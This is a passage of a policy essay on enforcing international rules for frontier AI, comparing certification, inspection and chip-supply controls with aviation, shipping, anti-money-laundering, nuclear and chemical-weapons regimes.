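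The free-rider problem doesn't disappear entirely, because the IAIO has to decertify any member that fails to enforce the standards, and every other member then has to ban that country's AI. This is easy enough if the country is Kenya. If the United States stopped enforcing, many members would prefer to ignore it rather than ban American AI.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the exit of a key market could also set off a cascade of departures. Suppose Japan's sales of AI products are worth 40 in the United States, 30 in the EU and 30 elsewhere, and its access to American AI is worth 50. While every country is a member, leaving would cost Japan all 100 of its sales. If the United States leaves, Japan has to ban American AI to keep its certificate, which costs it 50. Leaving would cost it 60 in sales to the remaining members, so it stays. But if the EU also leaves, perhaps because it too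 wants American models, Japan would lose only 30 in sales by leaving, so it does better outside.

Since Washington rejects international control of AI, a regime founded today would start without the United States, roughly as in this example after the American exit. The version without compulsory enforcement therefore seems a more realistic start. It would be weaker, but a member could keep its certificate without immediately giving up American models.

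### American ratings of other countries' aviation regulators

Aviation shows how an importing country can use an international standard and still decide for itself whether to enforce it. By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. A country's score is the percentage of applicable standard audit questions that it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for audits from 2022 to 2024. Countries scored lowest, averaging 57%, on resolving safety problems they had identified.

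If a regulator lets an airline keep flying below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". It puts a red flag beside the country's name on its website, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and sends the technical details to all member states, which decide how to respond.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of any country whose airlines want to fly to the United States. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* sets out eight elements of good oversight, taken from ICAO, and a country that fails even one goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing US routes but can't add any. Requiring all eight is a strict test, because a country with a 95% chance of meeting each element, independently of the others, would have only a 66% chance of meeting them all.

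The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not open new routes just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. The downgrade also hurt American airlines, which could no longer sell seats under their own codes on Mexican flights, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023. IATA said the restrictions had considerably affected Mexican airlines' growth, as Aviación al Día's *IATA welcomes Mexico's return to the FAA's Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2023) reports.

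Authorities can reach different conclusions about the same country. ICAO gave Thailand a red flag in 2015. That December, the FAA put the country in Category 2, while the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline. ICAO removed its flag in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Category 1 until 2025. Both decisions may have been right, since a country can lose its red flag without meeting every standard. But for more than seven years after ICAO removed the flag, the FAA's rating barred Thai airlines from starting flights to Los Angeles.

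The FAA presents its programme as a success. In a notice in the Federal Register (2022), it said that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies and that 90% of rated countries now met the standards. Some of that improvement may come from the FAA removing countries from its list when their airlines have stopped serving the United States and their regulators have not been in contact with it for years. If ten of a hundred rated countries fail the standards (Category 2) and the FAA removes five of them, the pass rate rises from 90% to almost 95% without any improvement in safety.

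A Mexican airline needs American passengers, so the United States can demand proof of good oversight. For AI, the positions are partly reversed because the leading developers are American and Chinese. The EU or India would be in the FAA's position, rating the American regulator and threatening to keep out products that European or Indian businesses want.

### Shipping inspections in port

The law of the sea gives the main responsibility for a ship to its flag state, the country where the owner registers it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's tonnage and earn registration fees, which gives them a reason not to be too strict. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

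European governments responded in 1982 with an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports, a practice called port state control. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs the faults. Nine such regional agreements now exist, and the US Coast Guard runs a separate system. Ports in a region share their results, so a ship can't escape a bad record by sailing from Rotterdam to Le Havre. The European agreement also ranks countries by the records of ships flying their flags. Ships from poorly ranked countries are inspected more often, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region.

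Several maritime conventions require port states to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that haven't joined. A flag state therefore can't offer shipowners an exemption by staying out. An AI agreement could copy this rule. If members tested every model offered in their markets, a developer would gain little by moving to a country outside the agreement.

Port inspectors judge individual ships, so a sound ship can unload its cargo even if its flag state has a poor safety record. The IAIO would judge whole countries, which would shut out a careful developer based in an uncertified one. Inspecting each product is fairer, but inspectors need access to it. A ship has to enter the port, whereas a model running on a computer in Virginia can serve customers in Rotterdam. The closest equivalent would be to require developers to give the importing country's testers access to a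 model before selling it there.

### Money-laundering lists and the banks

The G7 created the FATF in 1989. It has 40 members, including two regional organisations, and decides by consensus. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies that have much less say in the text. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, none of which was a member.

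The FATF keeps a blacklist of countries against which it asks governments to take countermeasures, and a grey list of countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses. Turkey and South Africa have both been on the grey list despite being FATF members. Wealthy members have fared better. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on revealing who really owns companies, but its overall assessment did not put the country on either list.

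Listing seems to change countries' laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing made countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing, largely because banks and investors treated those countries as riskier. Grey-listing doesn't require governments to impose sanctions, so this pressure comes from banks and investors protecting themselves.

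The effect on flows of money is harder to measure. In the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In a 2016 study of international bank payments, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent no fewer. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size, because the studies measure different things and listed countries often have other problems that would deter investors anyway.

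Better laws don't always reduce money laundering. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they caution that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess. The FATF's own 2022 review found that about half of the assessed countries had adequate laws on company ownership and that only 9% applied them effectively. A government can pass a law to get off a FATF list and then do little to enforce it, and an AI certificate based on legislation would encourage the same behaviour.

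Frontier AI also has no obvious equivalent of the banks, which avoid listed countries because regulators might fine them for handling dirty money. A hospital has no similar reason to avoid a model from an uncertified country, but an AI regime could create one by tying the hospital's liability and insurance premiums to certification. This would probably be easier than a ban, and the hospital's own lawyers would advise against using models from uncertified countries.

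### What research on treaties can tell an AI regime

Trager and colleagues support linking safety rules to trade by citing a large review of evidence on treaties, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The review collected 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with a co-author, the team searched about 24,000 records and the review covered 53 treaties.

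The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, so the review compared six policy areas by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average.

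In those five weaker areas, the review also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to do worse, possibly because each extra government wanted a concession.

Trager and colleagues combine two of these findings when they write that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws are the most likely to succeed. The review found that treaties *about* trade and finance work and, separately, that enforcement may help treaties about other things. A safety treaty may well work better if members enforce it through trade, and the FATF's record also suggests this, but the review supports the claim only indirectly.

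The method has limits too. A Z-statistic combines the size of an effect with how precisely researchers measured it, so a 1% improvement with a standard error of 0.25 points scores 4, while a 20% improvement with a standard error of 10 points scores 2. Governments may also agree to strong enforcement mainly where they already intended to comply, in which case the estimated effect of enforcement would include compliance that would have happened anyway.

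Shipping is among the areas where treaties have had no measurable effect, although Trager and colleagues treat it as a model. Tankers had about 25 large oil spills a year in the 1970s and about two a year in the 2010s. Treaties may have contributed, but so did better ships and navigation, and researchers can't easily separate these causes. It is just as hard to explain the fall in aviation accidents that Trager and colleagues mention, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers.

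An average across many countries is a poor guide to frontier AI, where two countries' compliance matters far more than everyone else's. The findings on enforcement and small negotiating groups are still worth taking seriously, since they support starting with a few committed importers rather than waiting for a UN treaty.

### The Brussels effect and a pooled market

A large market can sometimes spread its rules without certifying anyone. After the EU adopted its data-protection law in 2016, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft brought their privacy policies into line with it, and the law influenced regulations in at least 120 countries, according to work that Trager and colleagues cite. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect.

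Bradford gives five conditions for one market's rules to shape what companies do worldwide. The market must be large, its regulators must be capable, and they must want strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers. The company must also find it impractical or too expensive to make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

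Frontier AI meets the last condition only for some rules. A developer trains a large model once, so a requirement for training or laboratory security affects every customer worldwide. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that middle powers have much leverage but considers it infeasible to build separate AI products for one market. A filter on the model's answers, however, is much easier to vary by country.

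Developers can also release later in the strict market, or not at all. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU months after releasing it in the United States and Britain in 2023, and Meta withheld some of its models from EU users in 2024. If a developer releases a model in California in March and completes the European tests in June, the tests cannot stop someone from using the model to design a pathogen in April. For catastrophic risks, a market rule works only if it changes what the developer does before releasing the model anywhere.

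Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in October 2026 that middle powers combine their markets to get that result. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that, under the plan, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make market access conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr want a common agenda ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

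The countries named in the plan together produced about 29% of the world's output in 2024, slightly more than the United States. Any developer would be reluctant to give up a market of that size, but could much more easily ignore Brazil alone, which produced about 2%. Acting together would also let countries share testing capability. South Africa, for example, could rely on tests that Japan or the EU had run.

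But a developer would try to divide the coalition. It could offer India early access and low prices in return for an exemption, and the other members would have to decide whether to punish India. LaForge and Orr's coalition would therefore face the same free-rider problem as the IAIO and need a similar solution, such as sharing test results only with members that enforce the rule.

### Whether governments can block an AI service

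Governments can block hosted services fairly well, at least for law-abiding customers. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes. Using data on the work of more than 8,000 programmers, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around blocks increased.

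Individuals can evade a ban within days, but most large customers can't. A bank or a hospital won't run its business on a service it has to reach through a disguised connection, and a regulator can check its contracts and invoices. A ban would therefore cut most of a developer's revenue in a country, which gives the country leverage over the developer even if the ban stops few determined users.

Open-weight models are harder to restrict. In January 2025 the same Italian authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download and run DeepSeek's model. Products designed with AI would be harder still to check, since a customs officer can't tell which model was used to write the software in a car's brakes. The importer would have to declare it, and few importers know which models their suppliers'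 programmers use.

An import rule should probably cover only hosted services and products that contain a model. The IAIO's wider rule would create a lot of paperwork and add little safety, because the danger comes from access to a frontier model, not from a car designed with its help.

### Whether buyers would accept losing the best models

A threat to exclude a model works only if the developer believes it. Middle powers currently seem more worried about losing access to frontier models than interested in excluding them. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says middle powers need guaranteed access for productivity and for protection against cyberattacks. In June 2026, a directive from Washington took Fable 5 offline, and American allies lost the model as a side effect of a domestic decision. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes the fear and alienation these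 allies felt afterward.

At a meeting of specialists in Ottawa that month, one adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends a modest collective effort to preserve choice and bargaining power.

Buyers usually gain more from a valuable product than they pay for it, so a complete cut-off is likely to hurt them more than the seller. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, $9 billion of it from the coalition, whose economies produce about $32 trillion a year. If losing the developer's models cut that output by just 0.1%, the coalition would lose $32 billion a year, more than three times what the developer would lose.

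The coalition can improve its position by threatening to refuse only new, untested models while keeping those it has already tested. Its businesses would then lose a few months of progress and could switch to a competitor that had passed the tests. If this reduced the loss to 0.01% of output, or $3.2 billion, a standoff could cost the developer more than the coalition, provided that customers switched. A sensible rule would make an exception for new models that find software vulnerabilities and let selected defenders use them during the tests, because banks would want them for defence as soon as attackers elsewhere could use them.

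### The limits set by trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid countries from discriminating between foreign suppliers, but they allow measures necessary to protect life or health. Trager and colleagues conclude that the IAIO's restrictions would probably be lawful. A WTO panel would consider how important a restriction's goal is, how much the restriction contributes to that goal, how much it limits trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. WTO rules also treat measures based on an international standard more favourably, which is one advantage of having a body like the IAIO write the standard.

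The closest precedent is a US ban on shrimp from countries the US had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States applied it, partly because it kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from uncertified countries. The United States then made its rules more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld them in 2001.

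The IAIO would risk repeating this mistake, because a developer in an uncertified country could pass every test and still be barred from the market. Trager and colleagues defend country certification on the reasonable ground that good regulation requires a capable national regulator, but a safer design would also let such a developer submit to direct IAIO monitoring. This option would soften the harshest feature of country certification, which is that one careless laboratory could shut every AI company in its country out of the export market.

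Importing countries would also have to apply the rule to their own companies. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that an American ban on online gambling served to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic betting on horse races alike.

Governments can also invoke national security, although WTO panels have claimed the right to review such decisions since 2019 and the United States disputes that right. In practice, WTO law is a weak constraint on either side. A government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing, because the Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019. The United States would be more likely to answer a European ban on an American model with tariffs than with a lawsuit. The legal precedents still help keep a coalition together, because India or Japan would find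 it hard to defend a European rule that tested OpenAI's next model more strictly than Mistral's.

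## Inspection, export controls and the finding of a violation

A rule that treats OpenAI and Mistral alike can be enforced only if someone can find out what each company did before releasing a model. The developer's own government, an international agency, or a rival state using satellites and spies could check this.

| Inspector | Who sees trade secrets | Who could hide a breach | Who lacks the capacity |
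|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | The developer's own government | The developer, or the developer and its government together | Most governments, though few of them host a frontier developer |
| International inspectorate | The agency's staff, and perhaps the states they come from | A state that doesn't declare a site | Small states, unless the agency does the work for them |
| Rival state's intelligence services | The rival, as far as it can spy | Anyone whose breach leaves no visible trace | All but a handful of states |

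### Home regulators

Trager and colleagues would have home regulators oversee frontier firms, partly to keep the firms' secrets from other governments and partly because a domestic agency can respond quickly when a firm breaks a standard. The IAIO would offer to monitor firms itself only for states that lack the capacity to do so, such as Kenya.

The offer is sensible, but the IAIO's staff would gain their experience at small firms in countries with few secrets, and would learn about the laboratories in California and Hangzhou only from their regulators' reports.

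Those reports may contain little information. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models before Washington issued its June 2026 directive on the models, which came within about 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. A foreign government couldn't have learned from the directive whether the models had broken any rule.

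### International inspectors

The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes would monitor companies and data centres directly, as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. It would begin by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. Later it could monitor chips remotely, for example by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run would fail to answer in time, so the auditor would learn that it was in use but not what it was computing. Finally, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, where they might examine a few random racks for signs of tampering.

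AI companies will resist inspections. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had run a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention, and defectors revealed it.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that any gain in assurance may expose something valuable, so better monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem. Its example is the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

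Special hardware might reduce the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the University of Oxford, concludes that verifying rules for data centres seems possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme would put single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate centre, verified by both sides, to run privacy-preserving computations. This centre could, for example, confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without showing either side the code.

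Both governments would have to trust the chips in that centre, and past experience with arms inspections suggests this would be difficult. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. But the two countries never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

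### Rival states

Intelligence services don't need a country's permission to monitor it, so they can continue when cooperation ends. After Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in 2022, American satellites could still count its missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

AI models are harder for inspectors to tell apart than missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that had identical first stages, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Two AI models have no such physical difference. Satellite images can show the data centre where they were trained, but not which model skipped its safety tests.

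A rival's accusation is weak evidence for everyone else. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was trying to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence of this, and they were right.

Honest mistakes would be common too. Suppose one of a hundred data centres is breaking the rules, and a monitoring method flags 90% of violators and 5% of innocent sites. It would produce about six alarms, five of them false. Panda (2026) argues from nuclear experience in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. A government that treated all six alarms as cheating would probably destroy the agreement, so somebody has to investigate an alarm before anyone calls it a violation.

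### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors collect the evidence, but governments decide whether it shows a violation. Inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check a country's declarations. If what they find doesn't match, the Director General tells the Board of Governors, which can find the country in non-compliance by a simple majority and refer it to the UN Security Council. Any permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions.

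Finding a violation and punishing it can take years even if nobody uses a veto. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. IAEA inspectors confirmed undeclared work the following year, but the agency's Board put off a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran. The Board made the finding in September 2005 and reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, 52 months after the revelation. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell tenfold a year, it would fall about 20,000-fold in that time.

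Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that American complaints included Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts, which the agreement didn't cover. Iran began to reduce its compliance as the sanctions tightened. A government asked to open its data centres would have good reason to wonder whether passing the inspection would bring the promised benefits.

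In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and within two weeks Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. A year later, inspectors still needed access to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *IAEA chief says US-Iran deal grants agency access to Iranian nuclear sites*). Even after the bombing, the United States and Iran needed inspectors to account for this material, and a memorandum between them gave the IAEA the job of supervising Iran's nuclear commitments. JNS's *Grossi* (2026) reports that these include, at a minimum, diluting the enriched uranium on site.

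The 2015 agreement contained a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could similarly stop a suspect's chip imports after thirty days unless a council voted to let them continue.

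### Inspections that need a large majority to stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, too, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, needs a majority before it can accuse a state of a violation.

The suspect can still protect its secrets through "managed access", which under the convention lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors can still examine much of a chemical plant under these rules, but at a data centre they would need to examine the computers themselves. An AI agreement would therefore need its own list of what inspectors could see. It might, for instance, let them read logs of how many chips ran and for how long, but not the training code.

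The timetable would also have to change. The inspected state can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Nerve agents leave traces that are hard to clean up in four and a half days, but a developer could delete a model in minutes. Continuous monitoring at declared sites is therefore more important for AI, and challenge inspections are mainly useful for finding undeclared clusters.

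A powerful ally can also stop an investigation. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, which supported that government, vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate three times that autumn, and the investigation ended. The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify who had used chemical weapons, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia couldn't veto the OPCW's finding, although the members had no power to order sanctions. An AI agreement could separate findings from decisions about sanctions from the start, and let technical staff publish a finding without the council's consent.

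### Control of the chip supply

A government that controls an indispensable step in making AI chips can punish a violator even if that government has no seat on any council. Five places matter most for this kind of enforcement.

| Place | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, mainly Nvidia's; design software; some chip-making machines |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips, by the company TSMC |
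| Netherlands | The only machines that can print the finest circuits, made by ASML |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor |
| Japan | Silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and other machines |

The most advanced chips need all five contributions, so any one of these governments could interrupt future supply. Nuclear goods usually have several competing makers, and an embargo works only if all of them refuse to sell. If each supplier had a 90% chance of honouring an embargo, independently of the rest, a buyer who needed one willing seller out of ten would find one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a buyer who needed five different suppliers to all break the embargo would have a chance of one in 100,000. Smugglers have much better odds because they only need to find someone willing to sell finished chips.

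The United States has more power than the other four because it claims authority over many foreign products made with American software or machines. It can therefore forbid TSMC to supply a particular customer. Belfield thinks the other suppliers cooperate partly because they share American worries about China and depend on the United States as an ally.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 states coordinate their nuclear exports and decide by consensus, gives some idea of how a formal chip club would work. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out in 2008 against exempting India from the rule that customers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, but the United States persuaded every member to agree. India applied to join in 2016, and China has blocked its membership ever since. A great power can win an exception for a friend if it presses hard enough, and can keep a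 rival out by withholding consent. A chip club of these five suppliers would formally give Taiwan and the Netherlands the same veto as the United States, but the United States could still act under its own law if the club refused.

Chip controls also have value in negotiations. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that restoring and strengthening them would put the United States in a better position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. Using them as leverage would require Washington to be willing to relax them in return, and that offer will be worth less as China's own chips improve.

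### Tracking chips after their sale

Export controls affect new chips, but a developer could break an agreement with chips it already has. The MIRI draft would therefore require its members to locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. They would use sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them.

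*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires knowing where the chips are, on the grounds that remote monitoring can't yet be trusted. For example, an owner could refuse to install the update that turns the monitoring on. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and their visits could become less frequent once engineers had built tamper-resistant controls into the hardware.

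Belfield's version begins with a chip registry. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply most of the entries. Each chip would have a unique number, and random audits would check that chips were at their registered locations. Response times could also help verify location. A chip that answers a signal within five milliseconds can't be more than about 750 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

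Random audits are good at catching large diversions of chips but nearly useless against small ones. If 10,000 chips are missing from a registry of a million, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If 16 are missing, auditors would have to check about 170,000 for the same chance. Such audits could therefore achieve Belfield's aim of preventing secret frontier training, but they could not enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips, which would depend heavily on informants and intelligence.

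Governments could also change what chips can do. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a proposal from October 2026 to stop producing chips that can train frontier models. For perhaps ten years, factories would make only chips that run existing models. This would move much of the enforcement from thousands of data centres to a few factories, and give the governments that host those factories still more power. Somebody would still have to track the chips already in use.

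### Taiwan

Taiwan would have to help enforce nearly any agreement on chips, but it is unlikely to have a seat on the body that runs the agreement. China claims the island, and Taiwan lost its place in the UN system in 1971. Taiwan would almost certainly not get a seat on a council where China has a veto, as in the MIRI draft. A body without China could admit Taiwan more easily, but China would then have another reason to reject that body's standards.

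The IAEA found a practical solution to a similar problem. Taiwan ceased to be a member after Beijing took over China's seat, but the agency still inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. Taiwan accepts the inspections but has no vote on the Board that oversees them. It has more say in the World Trade Organization, which admits customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined as one in 2002 and takes part in decisions. An AI agreement could similarly admit "chip-producing territories", if Beijing agreed.

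To track new chips from the factory, inspectors would have to count them at TSMC's plants. Taipei would fear espionage and political pressure if Chinese officials did the counting, and Beijing might object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a separate country. The most likely compromise seems to be to have technical staff from other countries count the chips, under rules that leave Taiwan's status open.

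Taiwan could in theory demand a lot for its cooperation, since a slowdown at TSMC would hurt every frontier developer outside China. But it relies on the United States for its defence and can't easily refuse an American request. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which will gradually reduce what Taiwan can withhold. American diplomats would probably represent Taiwan's interests in negotiations, and they might trade those interests away for something they wanted more.

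### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. One is that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but disagree about AI. Belfield replies that the leading states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide evidence of how serious the threat is. This reply is only partly convincing, because governments that agree a danger exists can still disagree about what to give up to avoid it. The United States, for example, tests frontier models itself but still rejects international control.

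The second criticism is that inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is intangible. Belfield concedes this for a finished model but not for its training, which needs expensive and conspicuous equipment. If past trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. This is a good answer for training at the frontier, but it doesn't cover a stolen copy of a model or a developer who reaches the same capability a few years later with far fewer chips.

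Belfield argues that most assessments judge the IAEA very successful at building agreement on safeguards and at monitoring, in reply to other critics who say it has already failed. Belfield adds that the agency took more than a decade to develop its model inspection agreement. The IAEA has been better at monitoring declared material than at finding secret programmes. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq worked on a bomb, partly at the same site. The agency got wider inspection powers in 1997, but only in countries that accept them. An AI agency would probably also do well at monitoring registered data centres long before it could find hidden ones.

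*Look to the Skies* raises a different objection, that governments closely guarded nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life. This counts against inspecting everyone who uses AI, but much less against inspecting the few places that can train a frontier model.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the comparison fails, because a failure shows what not to copy. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one of the reviewed studies, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see the agency of American allies that Belfield expects in the same way.

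### Verifying how a developer works

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly propose constraining how developers build and release frontier AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that such constraints can take forms that others can verify, report on and independently audit. This avoids part of the difficulty with intangible software. Nobody can measure what a model will do in every situation, but an auditor can establish whether the developer ran a required test, which version of the model it tested, and whether it waited for the result before release.

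A developer could follow every step of a process rule and still produce a dangerous model, so the rule is only as good as the tests it requires. Much also depends on who chooses the auditor. If each company hires its own auditor, as under the American accord, Beijing has little reason to believe the report, and Washington would have the same doubt about an auditor chosen by Alibaba. Auditors approved by both governments would be more credible but would also see more secrets.

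*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) claims that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, and the proposal rests on that claim. Whether it is true depends on what a state expects to gain by racing alone. In an invented example, restraint by both is worth 10 to each, a race is worth 3 to each, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth 7, a state does better to hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, so inspections would only have to provide moderate confidence. If racing alone is worth 12, a state does better to race even if it is certain the other will hold back, and inspections can help only if they lead to penalties for violations.

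War on the Rocks similarly argues that advance warning of each other's training runs is attractive to rival states if neither expects a small lead to last, but that a state expecting a decisive and lasting advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends using the dialogue between the United States and China to prepare verification measures now. The leading state would give up little by doing so, and the measures would be ready if either government became less sure of winning.

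## How states without frontier developers gain or lose influence

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked other governments to support an international institution for frontier AI. Neither country has a frontier developer, so they were also asking for a say in rules that mostly American and Chinese companies would have to follow.

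The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

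Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the Call at its launch. Eleven of the countries are European, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, according to PYMNTS. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list.

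India and Japan were missing too. Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI* mentions both absences but gives no reason for either, and India doesn't appear to have explained its decision publicly. India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official behind the group, wants governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. India's membership may explain its absence, although Finland, Norway, Germany and Singapore are also members and all signed the Call.

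### What the Call leaves open

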